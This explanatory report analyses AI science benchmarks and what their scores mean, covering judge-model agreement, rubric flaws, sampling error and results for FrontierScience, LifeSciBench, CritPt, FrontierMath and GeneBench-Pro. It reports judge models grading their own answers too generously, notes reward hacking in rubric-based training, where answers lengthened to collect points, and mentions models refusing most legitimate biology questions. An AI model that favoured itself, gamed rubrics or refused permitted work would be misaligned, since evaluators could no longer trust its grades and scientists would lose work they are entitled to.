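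Some newer evidence is more favourable to judge models. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then grade all the answers. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the judges only 0.2%. Removing the rubric's detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. Also removing the official answer lowered a measure of consistency between judges from 0.888 to 0.628 and raised scores by about 7 percentage points. This suggests that judges do well when a rubric gives the correct content, such as the expected equation, and less well when they must decide what counts as a good explanation.

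Lin's questions were for school leavers, and no people graded the answers. Judges can agree with one another and still all be wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human verdicts made judges agree more with one another, but no more with people.

A claim that a judge is as good as an expert can also mean very little if the experts disagree. In *InsightPro* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's scores for research ideas correlated at 0.59 with three experts' scores, but the experts' scores correlated with one another at only 0.57. *NoeVera* (2026) has stronger evidence, but from a smaller sample of 36 answers. Agreement was 0.78 between the judges and two human graders, and 0.79 between the two humans.

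### Judges that favour their own answers

GPT-5 graded the answers in FrontierScience and was also one of the models tested. It tied for first place on the research tasks with the newer GPT-5.2 and beat GPT-5.1, which Wang and colleagues call surprising. GPT-5 may have been that good, but it may also have graded its own answers too generously.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how much judge models favour their own answers. They counted how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio above 1 means that the judge favours its own answers.

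On programming tasks, where running the code shows whether a criterion is met, GPT-5's ratio was about 20. The ratio describes only GPT-5's mistakes, which were rare, since it judged 97% of the criteria correctly. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written rubrics, the ratio was 1.54, and GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no clear preference there, and one Llama model graded its own answers more harshly than others'. The HealthBench figures are less certain than those for code because they were checked against a majority vote of five other models.

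A 4-point bias in scores could shift a pass rate by more than 4 points, because a small change in score can turn a fail into a pass. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 favoured itself on FrontierScience, but another group could check by having a judge model from a different company grade new answers to the public tasks.

You et al. compared two AI judges on FrontierPhysics. Their main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When they repeated some of the grading with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, almost all of the pass or fail decisions for GPT-6 Astra stayed the same, but the Claude judge was more lenient than the OpenAI judge towards Claude models.

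Hiding the models' names from judges doesn't seem to reduce their bias much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared judges that knew which model had written an answer with judges that didn't, and the bias differed by only about 8%. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from different companies reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

Model families can score differently for reasons other than favouritism. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) reports that rubric scores still varied by family among answers that did equally well on checkable results. Some models may have used valid methods that the checks didn't cover, or the judge may have given them higher scores for style.

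### Do longer answers score higher?

A rubric that gives points for mentioning things but seldom deducts them rewards answers that cover more material. Sharma and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score for two of their three research assistants. Length would account for less than a tenth of the variation in those two assistants' scores, and some of that is legitimate, since a longer report may contain more useful information.

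Wang, Jung and colleagues varied the length of answers using a GPT-5 setting that controls how much the model writes. Answers 31% shorter scored 3 points lower, and answers 32% longer scored about 1 point higher. The team calls the effect minimal, but in physics the shorter answers lost 7 points. Lin found that judges did not favor longer answers when they graded against a rubric.

The effect could grow if developers train models to score well on rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria that reward mentioning something, but also contained more claims that could be wrong. The study doesn't show that the rubrics made the answers longer, but a model trained this way could still gain points on a test like FrontierScience by saying more, without getting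 better at research.

### What OpenAI has published about its graders

Wang and colleagues state that GPT-5's judgements "did not meaningfully differ" from human ones when both used the rubric. They don't say how many answers people graded, or how often people and the model disagreed about whether an answer passed. Their half-point limit on the difference between human and model grades is a target, not a measured result. They averaged the results for research tasks over 30 attempts, which should mostly even out the judge's occasional errors but won't help if it misreads a criterion the same way every time.

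Liu and colleagues describe a better check for LifeSciBench. Independent experts graded a sample of answers from different kinds of tasks, and the team compared the experts' scores with the automated ones. Liu and colleagues say they report the correlation, the average error and the agreement on passes, but the preprint contains none of these figures. They also don't name the grading model, so readers can't tell whether an OpenAI model graded GPT-Rosalind's answers.

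The LifeSciBench team already made the comparison, so it could presumably publish the figures with little extra work. The most useful figure would be the agreement on answers that score between 60% and 80%, where a small error can change the result.

### Does a rubric reward only its author's approach?

In the plastics task from FrontierScience, the model must explain how a weak base and a mild oxidant can turn the first plastic into the final one. An answer earns one of the ten points for proposing that the base and the oxidant first form a loosely bound pair, called a charge-transfer complex, and another for explaining how this pair activates the plastic. The rubric describes this mechanism as "proposed", yet a chemist who argues well for a different one would lose both points and could lose only one more and still pass.

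The phthalocyanine rubric has a similar problem, since the task doesn't mention the reactions with hydroxide and hydrazine. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical tests, calls such criteria "misaligned" or "rigid" if they impose needlessly narrow requirements that aren't in the task.

Graders can fairly give points for something the task didn't request. Sharma and colleagues deliberately include criteria for what a well-informed person would expect, such as the side effects of a treatment. Experts often see problems that nobody asked them about, and a test of research ability should reward that. Such a criterion is unfair only if a good expert could reasonably leave the point out.

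LifeSciBench checks that each question matches its rubric, which directly guards against unfair criteria, but the cervical cancer task suggests that this check misses some. The task asks for the one or two most promising targeted therapies and for measurements of the molecules they would attack. The rubric's recommendations involve two target molecules, NECTIN4 and HER3, but it also gives points for three others.

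One of those three, F3, is worth nine points, including six for measurements. If the other targets are worth the same, the rubric totals 100, and an answer that discusses only the two recommended targets can earn at most 73. If it also leaves out the remark about checkpoint inhibitors, which the task didn't ask for either, the maximum falls to 70, the pass mark. An answer that does only what the task says therefore has almost no room for error, though the extra criteria have some justification, since a careful analyst might well list the other candidates before choosing.

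Test makers can reduce this problem by planning for more than one good answer. Under the guidelines for *LabOPBench* (2026), a test of laboratory decisions, writers are to record every scientifically equivalent approach they know of, so that graders don't accept only one. Writers will still miss some, so You and colleagues had reviewers read agents' attempts before accepting a task, to look for correct work that the grading would reject. Common faults included unclear instructions and numerical limits so tight that agents with a correct physical model failed. Wang and colleagues also read answers that failed, but they describe only the models' mistakes, not any in the rubrics.

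## What models score on rubric-graded research tasks

In the first FrontierScience results, from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 77% of the olympiad questions correctly but passed only 25% of the research tasks. Wang and colleagues tested nine models from four companies without web access. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored within a percentage point of GPT-5.2 on the olympiad questions, and OpenAI's older GPT-5 tied with GPT-5.2 on the research tasks.

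Part of the gap between 77% and 25% comes from the pass mark, because a research answer can earn six of ten points and still fail. The filtering against OpenAI's models affected both halves of the test and probably lowered both figures.

OpenAI concluded that models could already support the parts of research that involve structured reasoning, while scientists still framed the problems and checked the results. The test supports at most the claim about structured reasoning, because the problem in every task is already framed.

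### Reasoning effort and subject

A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and users can set how much it reasons. More reasoning raised GPT-5.2's research score from 18% to 25% and its olympiad score from 67.5% to 77.1%. But OpenAI's older o3 did slightly worse on the research tasks at the "high" setting than at "medium", which surprised Wang and colleagues.

Models did best on the chemistry research tasks, less well on biology and worst on physics. On the olympiad questions, chemistry was also easiest, but biology was hardest. The rubrics may explain some of the differences between subjects on the research tasks. In the phthalocyanine task, a general remark about light absorption can earn half a point. In the task about waves in a magnetized plasma, most of the printed criteria require a specific equation, and several of the equations follow from one general formula.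 A model that makes an algebra mistake in that formula can also lose points on the equations that follow from it.

One of the plasma criteria, on wave frequencies in a cold plasma, also seems to contain a mistake. These frequencies depend on P, the squared ratio of the plasma frequency to the frequency at which electrons circle the magnetic field. Without its small temperature term, the rubric's formula for the squared wave frequencies is ½[5 + P ± √(9 − 6P + 4P²)]. The last term under the root should be P², not 4P². For P = 1, the rubric's formula gives about 4.3 and 1.7, but the correct values are 4 and 2, and another criterion in the same rubric implies the 2. A model that did the algebra correctly could therefore lose a point.

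### How far off a score of 25% could be

The 60 public research tasks are a small sample of the tasks that scientists could have written. If a model passes a share p of such tasks in the long run, its score in a single run on n of them has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.25 and n = 60, the standard error is √(0.1875/60) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points. The model's pass rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be from 14% to 36%, which is two standard errors either side of 25%.

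Wang and colleagues ran every research task 30 times, which removes most of the luck in individual answers but none of the luck in the choice of tasks. The standard error of GPT-5.2's score is therefore somewhere between about 1 point and 5.6 points. It would be about 1 point if the model had a 25% chance of passing every task. It would be 5.6 points if the model always passed the same 15 tasks and always failed the other 45, because repetition would then make no difference.

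The rise from 18% to 25% is almost certainly real for these 60 tasks, since each score averages 1,800 answers. It is much less certain that GPT-5.2 would gain seven points on 60 different tasks. The order of the subjects is even less certain, because with only 20 tasks per subject, the standard error can reach 9.7 points. Another set of tasks could easily put physics ahead of biology. Testing nine models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all took the same 20 physics tasks.

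When two models each take the test once, their ranking means little unless the gap between their scores is large. If two equally good models disagree on k tasks, the chance that one of them passes all k is 2 × (½)ᵏ, which is 6.3% for five tasks and 3.1% for six. A lead of fewer than six tasks, or ten percentage points, is therefore never significant at the usual 5% level. If each model also passes some tasks that the other fails, the lead has to be larger. It would have to be about 15 points if both models scored around 25% and their results were unrelated.

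### Later FrontierScience scores

Several websites collect later scores on the 60 public tasks. Most of the figures below come from Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research*, which lists results from May 2026. The scores for the two agents running GPT-5.4 come from Wizwand's *Scientific Research on FrontierScience Research track*, which lists results from April, and the score for Meta's Muse Spark comes from LLM Stats' *FrontierScience Research*.

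| System | Score on the research tasks |
|---|---|
| EvoMaster, an agent running GPT-5.4 | 53.3% |
| Muse Spark | 38.3% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.2% |
| Argus, an agent, run in parallel | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% |
| OpenClaw, an agent running GPT-5.4 | 18.3% |
| Argus, run alone | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 11.7% |
| GLM-5.0 | 8.3% |

Eight of these eleven scores correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 60 (38.3% is 23 tasks), which is what a single run would produce. The order of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore means very little. Muse Spark's 13-point lead over GPT-5.2 may be real, but with a gap of this size, that depends on which tasks each model passed.

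EvoMaster leads OpenClaw by 21 tasks, far too many to be due to chance. Both agents used the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it or from how their developers ran the test. But OpenClaw is a weak baseline. It scored lower with GPT-5.4 than OpenAI did with the older GPT-5.2 and no agent software, so OpenClaw may have lowered the model's score.

The rubrics for this test are online next to the tasks, so an agent that can search the web might find them. OpenAI avoided this in its own runs by not allowing browsing. An agent's high score is convincing only if its developers also disabled browsing, or at least blocked the pages with the answers.

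None of these scores is for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI left FrontierScience out of the results tables for both. The 25% score from December 2025 is a starting point, and current models would probably score higher.

### LifeSciBench scores by model

OpenAI has kept reporting LifeSciBench. The June 2026 preprint by Liu and colleagues gives these results for the full 750 tasks:

| Model | Average rubric score | Pass rate |
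|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

With 750 tasks, the standard error of a pass rate is at most 1.8 points, so GPT-Rosalind's lead is much larger than sampling error would explain. GPT-5.5's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is not, and another reason to ignore it is that GPT-5.5 graded its own answers. Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life sciences research, identified GPT-5.5 as the judge model in an interview with Buntz (2026), *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*. Even a slight bias toward its own answers would be enough to put GPT-5.5 ahead of Gemini.

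Gemini was also the sole leader on 214 tasks. Its wins came more often on difficult tasks involving DNA or protein sequences, chemical structures and other exact outputs. A laboratory that mostly needs such outputs might be better off with Gemini than with a model that scores higher overall.

GPT-Rosalind's lead also deserves some caution. According to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), the company designed LifeSciBench to measure and improve this model. Even without training on its tasks, a developer that watches one test closely will tend to fix the weaknesses it reveals. On three other OpenAI tests, GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points (genomics analysis), 2.4 points (medicinal chemistry) and 7.4 points (laboratory protocols). Its gain of 5.7 points in average score on LifeSciBench is within that range. The gain of more than ten points in pass rate looks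 more impressive mainly because of the 70% threshold.

### Which kinds of work are hardest

The overall pass rate conceals large differences between tasks. These are OpenAI's figures for GPT-Rosalind:

| Kind of task | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Scientific communication | 71.1% |
| Translation from laboratory to patients | 57.7% |
| Design and optimization | 30.7% |
| Analysis | 30.3% |
| Text only | 45.1% |
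| With attached files or links | 28.1% |
| Constructing something, such as a DNA construct | 27.3% |
| Answer is a sequence or structure | 24.0% |
| Answer is a number | 14.8% |

The communication score is based on only nine tasks and has a standard error of about 15 points, so it is weak evidence. On translation tasks, such as deciding what an animal study implies for a clinical trial, GPT-5.5 passed only 36.8% and GPT-Rosalind scored 21 points higher.

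Both models did worse on tasks with files or links, and the gap was wider for GPT-Rosalind, the better model. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% of the text-only tasks and 21.9% of those with files or links, a difference of 8 points. For GPT-Rosalind the difference was 17 points. It improved on GPT-5.5 much more at reasoning from a written description than at extracting evidence from a figure or a large data file.

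Liu and colleagues call the use of artifacts a "major bottleneck". They are probably right, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two groups contain different tasks. A task that comes with a data file is likely to involve analysis, which might be hard even if the question included the relevant numbers. A better experiment would be to give models the same task twice, once with the raw file and once with the needed information already extracted. The difference between the scores would show how much having to work with the raw file lowers performance.

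All five models are weak at giving exact answers. GPT-Rosalind met 46.9% of the rubric criteria about sequences and structures, and Grok 4.3 met 18.0%. GPT-Rosalind scored 8.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 on criteria about explaining mechanisms, but only 0.1 points higher on criteria that require generating or constructing something.

OpenAI notes that stricter grading may explain some of this. A vague paragraph can still earn partial credit, while a number outside the accepted range earns nothing. That strictness is often appropriate for laboratory work. For example, a small interfering RNA is a short strand that silences a gene by matching part of its messenger RNA. A scientist orders one by specifying each letter of its sequence, so a good explanation of how to design it can't replace the correct sequence.

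### The tasks that no model passed

On 171 of the 750 tasks (22.8%), none of the five models ever produced a passing answer. On another 93, only one model did. Liu and colleagues also count 261 tasks that even the best model passed less than 20% of the time. About 61% of these involve design or analysis.

The best model earned less than half of the points on 167 of these 261 tasks. On the other 94, it earned at least half, but rarely enough to pass.

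Models produced at least one passing answer on 579 tasks, or 77%. The best model's average pass rate is less than half of that. Much of the shortfall is therefore due to unreliability, since models can sometimes produce a good answer to a task they usually fail. A scientist could benefit from asking several models and choosing the best reply, but only if she can recognize it. Some of the isolated passes will also have come from the judge occasionally grading too leniently.

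Some of the 171 tasks may also be faulty. Given the audits of other difficult tests, these tasks are the obvious place to start looking for errors in LifeSciBench.

### What GPT-6 Astra's 60.3% means

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 60.3% on LifeSciBench for GPT-6 Astra and 59.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without stating whether these were average scores or pass rates. If they were pass rates, the pass rate would have risen from 36% to 60% in three months.

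Astra's 60.3% and Sol's 59.9% are almost certainly average scores, not pass rates. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July, it listed the same figure for Sol alongside 50.4% for GPT-5.5. In the June preprint, GPT-5.5 had an average score of 51.9% and a pass rate of 25.7%, so the July figure is close to its average score and nearly double its pass rate. Astra's 60.3% should therefore be compared with GPT-Rosalind's average score of 57.6%, not its pass rate of 36.1%. Between the preprint's two best models, the pass rate rises about 1.8 points for each point of average score. If that ratio holds, Astra passes roughly 40% of the tasks.

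Even this comparison is approximate. A footnote to the September results calls the test "LifeSciBench Gold v1", which may be a selection from the 750 tasks, and OpenAI reports each model's best result at any effort setting. According to the same footnote, Anthropic's Claude Fable models are missing because they refuse to answer most of the questions, so a score would reflect their safety restrictions more than their knowledge of biology.

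The 0.4-point difference between Sol and Astra is too small to be meaningful, which is surprising because the same two models scored 83.0% and 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Perhaps models are improving more slowly at applied biology than at mathematics. Scores may also be approaching the highest level that the rubrics allow, given how narrow some of the criteria are. A human baseline would help to decide between these explanations.

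### How the answers go wrong

Wang and colleagues read the models' work on FrontierScience and found errors in reasoning or logic, poor understanding of niche concepts, calculation mistakes, and wrong facts. They give no counts, so it is unclear which kind of failure lost the most points.

It would be useful to know why an answer fell short, because the remedies differ. A model can check calculations if it can run code and look up facts if it can search, but OpenAI's runs did not allow browsing. More reasoning might catch a gap in the logic, which would be consistent with GPT-5.2's improvement at higher reasoning effort. It is less likely to fix an answer like the one on phthalocyanines, which lacked a particular piece of chemistry.

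The models tested on LifeSciBench had internet access, but in some answers they still used the wrong evidence or missed constraints. In others, they reasoned well about the evidence but didn't turn it into a decision that a scientist could act on. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' limitations "are not simply gaps in biological knowledge".

Some of these failures would matter less in ordinary use. Each model had one chance to answer, with no follow-up questions, whereas a scientist who notices that a plan exceeds the budget can say so and quickly get a new one. A number taken from the wrong column of a large spreadsheet is more dangerous, because the rest of the answer may look sensible and the scientist would have to open the file to find the mistake.

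## Derivation, proof and data analysis with checkable answers

Much of the doubt about FrontierScience and LifeSciBench scores comes from the rubrics and from the models that apply them. Test makers can avoid both by choosing research problems whose answers a program can check, such as a number, an algebraic expression or a piece of code. A program can also check a proof written in a formal language, but a proof in ordinary mathematical prose still needs a referee.

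Checkable answers have drawbacks. The writer has to narrow each question until it has only one right answer. Because only the final answer is graded, a model gets no credit for work that is nearly all correct, and bad reasoning can go unnoticed when the answer is right. If the answer key is wrong, as it was for many FrontierMath problems, the grading program will consistently reject correct answers.

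### Physics problems that nobody has published

CritPt applies this approach to physics. For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 physicists wrote 71 problems, called challenges, based on their own research. They compare a challenge to a warm-up exercise that a supervisor might give a new graduate student. They also split the challenges into 190 smaller questions, called checkpoints, with two to four per challenge. Each challenge took more than 40 hours of expert work on average.

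The question writers wanted answers that a model could neither look up nor guess. Some altered a published result, some applied a known method to a new system, and others asked for a step that a paper had skipped. Many physics results are easy to guess because they come out as 0, ½ or π whatever the details of the system, so the writers asked for answers such as long decimals, large integers or complicated expressions. When they needed a yes-or-no question, they asked several related ones and gave credit only if all the answers were right.

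A model solves the problem by any method and then copies its final answer into a code template. A program compares this with the expert's answer. It accepts numbers within a tolerance set by the expert, uses algebra software to test whether two expressions are equivalent, and runs functions on test inputs. Zhu and colleagues keep the answers to 70 of the challenges private. Developers can submit answers to an online server, but only for all 70 at once, and the server returns only the share that is correct.

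### One challenge, worked through

The one challenge with a published solution is about detecting errors in a quantum computer. Qubits are the quantum counterpart of bits, and the operations on them, called gates, sometimes go wrong. One defence is to spread the information in two "logical" qubits over four physical ones, so that most errors break a pattern the experimenters can check. If a check fails, they discard the run. The challenge is to calculate how good the quantum state is in the runs they keep.

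In the model of errors, each two-qubit gate fails with probability p, and a failure produces one of 15 errors, all equally likely. The first checkpoint uses a circuit with two such gates, each of which entangles one pair of qubits. Three of the 15 errors happen to leave an entangled pair unchanged, and the other 12 spoil it. The fidelity, here the probability that both pairs are intact, is therefore

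F = (1 − 12p/15)².

The second checkpoint uses the same circuit but discards the runs in which a check fails. The 12 harmful errors on a pair fall into three types with four errors each, so each type has a probability of 4p/15. The checks miss the damage only if both pairs suffer the same type, which happens with probability 3 × (4p/15)² = 16p²/75. The surviving runs are those in which both pairs are intact and those in which the checks missed the damage, so the fidelity among them is

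F = 1 − (16p²/75) / [(1 − 4p/5)² + 16p²/75].

If 1% of gates fail, the chance of a bad state falls from 1.6% to about 0.002%, and the experimenters discard 1.6% of their runs.

The full challenge has five two-qubit gates and a fifth qubit that helps to reveal errors. An early error can now spread through the later gates. Of the 75 possible single errors, the checks detect 68 and the other seven are harmless. A bad state can therefore survive only if at least two gates fail, and for small p its probability is about 16p²/25. Many physicists would accept that estimate, but CritPt requires the exact formula, a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials with coefficients such as 253952/50625.

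Finding the answer to the full challenge means accounting for 16⁵, or about a million, combinations of errors, which is tedious by hand but quick for a computer. Without tools, GPT-5 solved both of the simpler checkpoints in all five attempts but never solved the full challenge. When it could run code, it solved the full challenge in four of five attempts, so it probably understood the physics but couldn't keep track of the combinations without code. With web search added, it succeeded in only two of five, though with so few attempts the drop may be due to chance.

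### CritPt scores, old and new

When CritPt came out in September 2025, GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the challenges without tools, 10.6% with code, and 12.6% with code and web search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was next with 2.0%. Few of the successes were reliable. Without tools, GPT-5 solved only three of the 70 challenges in at least four of its five attempts.

GPT-5 still got most of the smaller questions, called checkpoints, wrong. It answered 15.3% of them correctly, or 20.0% if it saw the correct answer to each checkpoint before starting the next. Since four out of five were wrong even when earlier mistakes could not carry over, most of the difficulty lay within the individual steps. Physicists who had tried models in their own work told Zhu and colleagues that checking a long, plausible answer sometimes took longer than solving the problem.

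Scores have risen quickly, though Zhu and colleagues thought the test might stay difficult for new models for "a substantial amount of time". The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview reached 9.1% in an early independent run. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* describes an agent that later reached 31.4% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, just ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro at 30.6%. The same agent raised the score of Kimi K2.6, a weaker model, from 8% to 21.4%. The best result in Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* is now 35.7%, about six times GPT-5's original score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 achieved it without an agent's tools.

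Even 35.7% probably understates what current models can do in physics. The CritPt team has released CritPt v2, a revised set of problems that models attempt with a tool for running code. According to Artificial Analysis, seven frontier models solved 30 of the 70 problems in all five attempts at its release, so each must have scored at least 43%, more than any model has scored on the original. The code tool surely accounts for some of the difference, and repairs to faulty problems may account for the rest.

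Artificial Analysis now leaves those 30 problems out of the version that counts towards its overall ranking of models. A model that solves all 30 and 12 of the other 40 scores 60% on CritPt v2 but 30% on the hard subset. Anyone who compares hard-subset scores with the older ones will underestimate the progress.

### Final answers and full proofs in mathematics

FrontierMath works the same way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the corrected version. That matches 40 out of 41 problems, and the scores of the three Claude models in the same table also match whole numbers out of 41. If the test has 41 problems, Astra missed one.

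OpenAI's access to many FrontierMath questions could have helped its model, Astra, but that access can't explain most of the score, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% without such an arrangement. The two models' scores differ by only four problems, too few to show that Astra is better at mathematics.

A model can give a correct final answer without being able to prove it. For example, it can find a formula by working out the first few cases and extrapolating the pattern. The result is a conjecture, even if it is right. First Proof, which takes its questions from mathematicians' unpublished work, is stricter because it requires complete proofs.

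In February's pilot round, companies' internal systems did much better than their public models, and outsiders couldn't see how. The organizers therefore required publicly available models for the second batch, in June 2026. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the new rules.

The organizers paid experts to referee the answers and brought them together at Harvard for two days. Journals take half a year or more to review a typical proof. The referees counted a proof as correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, which journals call "accept with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores are ranges.

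OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the ten problems. A system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University came first with six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could consult a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. In one case, an AI system completed an approach that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. The ability to do such tedious work is useful in research, but Howlett also describes large amounts of worthless output that people had to sort through.

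Refereeing brings back some of the human judgement that checkable answers are meant to avoid. Still, experts are more likely to agree on whether a proof works than on whether an explanation deserves half a point. Speed is a bigger worry, because with four systems and ten problems there could have been 40 proofs to judge in two days, and a subtle gap in a long argument is easy to miss.

GPT-5.5 Pro's six or seven out of ten on proofs and Astra's 97.6% on final answers don't show that models are much worse at proofs, because ten problems is a very small test and GPT-5.5 Pro is an older model than Astra. Newer models have also proved theorems outside any test, including stronger bounds on the gaps between prime numbers.

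### Data sets with traps in them

Data analysis is harder to turn into a test with one right answer. Two good analysts may exclude slightly different outliers from the same data and get different results, so a strict answer key would count one sound analysis as wrong. A key loose enough to accept both may also accept a careless analysis that happens to come out close.

OpenAI's GeneBench-Pro is a set of 129 problems in genomics and related fields. In *GeneBench-Pro*, Li and Ho (2026) present it as a test of analyses that inform a later scientific or medical decision. An agent receives data files, a short description of the experiment and a quantity to estimate. It can run code in a workspace with standard scientific software.

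OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) explains that all the data are synthetic. The company wrote the simulations that produced them, so it knows the true answer to each problem and can decide which mistakes will matter.

In an invented example of such a trap, an agent must estimate from simulated data how much a gene variant raises the level of a protein in the blood. The true answer is 2 units. The laboratory measured the samples in two batches, and the measurements in the second batch are 5 units too high. That batch contains 80% of the people with the variant but only 20% of those without it. If the agent ignores the batches and compares everyone with the variant to everyone without it, it will find a difference of 2 + 5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 5 units. To find about 2, it has to notice the problem and compare people within each batch.

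Suppose the test accepts anything between 1.8 and 2.2. Excluding a few more outliers might change a good estimate from 2.0 to 2.1, which still passes, but an estimate that ignores the batches always falls outside the range. OpenAI uses ablation studies to confirm that its tests separate sound analyses from flawed ones in this way, trying plausible but wrong analyses and making sure they fail. It also reads the agents' work for unintended shortcuts to the right number.

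Liu and colleagues say of the original GeneBench that this method leaves "only a single unique path" to the correct result. That is a little too strong for GeneBench-Pro, which should accept reasonable differences between analysts. In the invented example, the agent has to account for the batches but can choose its own rule for outliers.

Synthetic data contain only the complications that somebody thought to include, while real data also contain unexpected ones. An agent trained on many simulated data sets could learn to check for the usual complications and still miss a new one. A high score on GeneBench-Pro would therefore be weaker evidence than a high score on real data with a trustworthy answer. A low score is easier to interpret, since an agent that misses planted complications will probably miss natural ones too.

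Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems. They estimated that a typical one would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, but OpenAI doesn't report that anyone tried to solve them. Alexander Strudwick Young, a geneticist who reviewed some of the problems, thought a graduate student would find them challenging without repeated feedback from an experienced supervisor. A specialist working alone might therefore score well below 100%.

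In June 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems, or 31.5% in a more expensive "Pro" mode. GPT-5 had scored below 5% when OpenAI began work on the original GeneBench. OpenAI suggested models might saturate the new test by the end of the year. In September it reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for Sol.

### Why mathematics is so far ahead

Astra gets almost every problem right on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and fails most of GeneBench-Pro, although a program can check the answers to both.

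A common explanation is the way models are trained. Developers improve reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. This works best when a program can check the answers, and mathematics has many such problems, which probably explains why it improved first. Training is a less convincing reason for data analysis to stay behind, because a company that can simulate 129 data sets with known answers can simulate thousands more for training. Good ones may be expensive to make, though, since each needs realistic traps and an expert to confirm that the intended analysis is correct.

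Messy inputs are another likely cause, and there is some direct evidence for this. Lex Flagel, who directs data science at the genomics company Gencove and reviewed GeneBench-Pro problems, thought that they required knowledge of the subject, attention to discrepancies in the data, and the right analytical tools. Most agents seemed to fail on the discrepancies, such as samples with swapped ancestry labels, and Flagel said they "aren't cautious enough about data issues". This is one reviewer's impression, but it agrees with the LifeSciBench results, in which models did worse on tasks that came with files.

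Messy data matters more because mistakes in analysing it can be hard to notice. Mistakes in mathematics are often easier to notice, because a false step tends to lead to a contradiction and a model can test a suspicious formula on small cases. An analyst who overlooks the batches in the invented study gets an answer of 5 units, which looks reasonable. Nothing in the data shows that this answer is wrong, so the agent has to look for a problem without any sign that there is one.

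In mathematics, the problem statement also lists the assumptions the solver can rely on, while in data analysis, deciding which assumptions are safe is a large part of the job. Scores can fall quickly when a problem requires several such decisions. If it requires five independent decisions and an agent makes each one correctly 82% of the time, the agent will solve only 0.82⁵, or 37%, of such problems, which happens to be Astra's score. Such an agent would be a useful assistant to an analyst who checks its decisions, but a poor replacement for the analyst.

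The instructions may have caused some of those failures. Cyrillus Tan, a researcher at the New York Genome Center who also reviewed problems, warned that the wording of a task can greatly affect which analyses seem allowed. An agent may notice a suspicious group of samples but leave them in because nobody said it could remove data.

OpenAI could tell these explanations apart with little extra work by rerunning the same problems and giving Astra a list of the traps in each. If Astra's score rose to 80%, the skill it lacked would be noticing the traps. If its score stayed near 40%, it would be failing at the statistics as well.

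Part of the gap also comes from how and when the tests were made. FrontierMath is more than a year older than GeneBench-Pro, so developers have had longer to improve on problems like those in it. OpenAI used its own models to make the GeneBench-Pro problems harder, as it did with FrontierScience, though rival models still mostly did worse than OpenAI's.

### Is there a "growing chasm"?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, this matters a great deal for research, because most scientific work has no answer key. A model could keep setting records in mathematics but barely improve at interpreting odd results.

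Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, provides a rough test, using OpenAI's figures for both models. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from real scientific practice, which an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer.

| Test | How the answer is checked | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The final answer must be correct | 83.0% | 97.6% |
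| Terminal-Bench-Science | The work must pass every automatic test | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| GeneBench-Pro | The estimate must be close to a known value | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| LifeSciBench | A model applies an expert's rubric | 59.9% | 60.3% |

The largest gain by far is on a verifiable test, and scores on the only open-ended test barely changed. But GeneBench-Pro is as verifiable as the other two verifiable tests, and scores on it rose by less than five points, so something besides the lack of an answer key must be slowing progress there.

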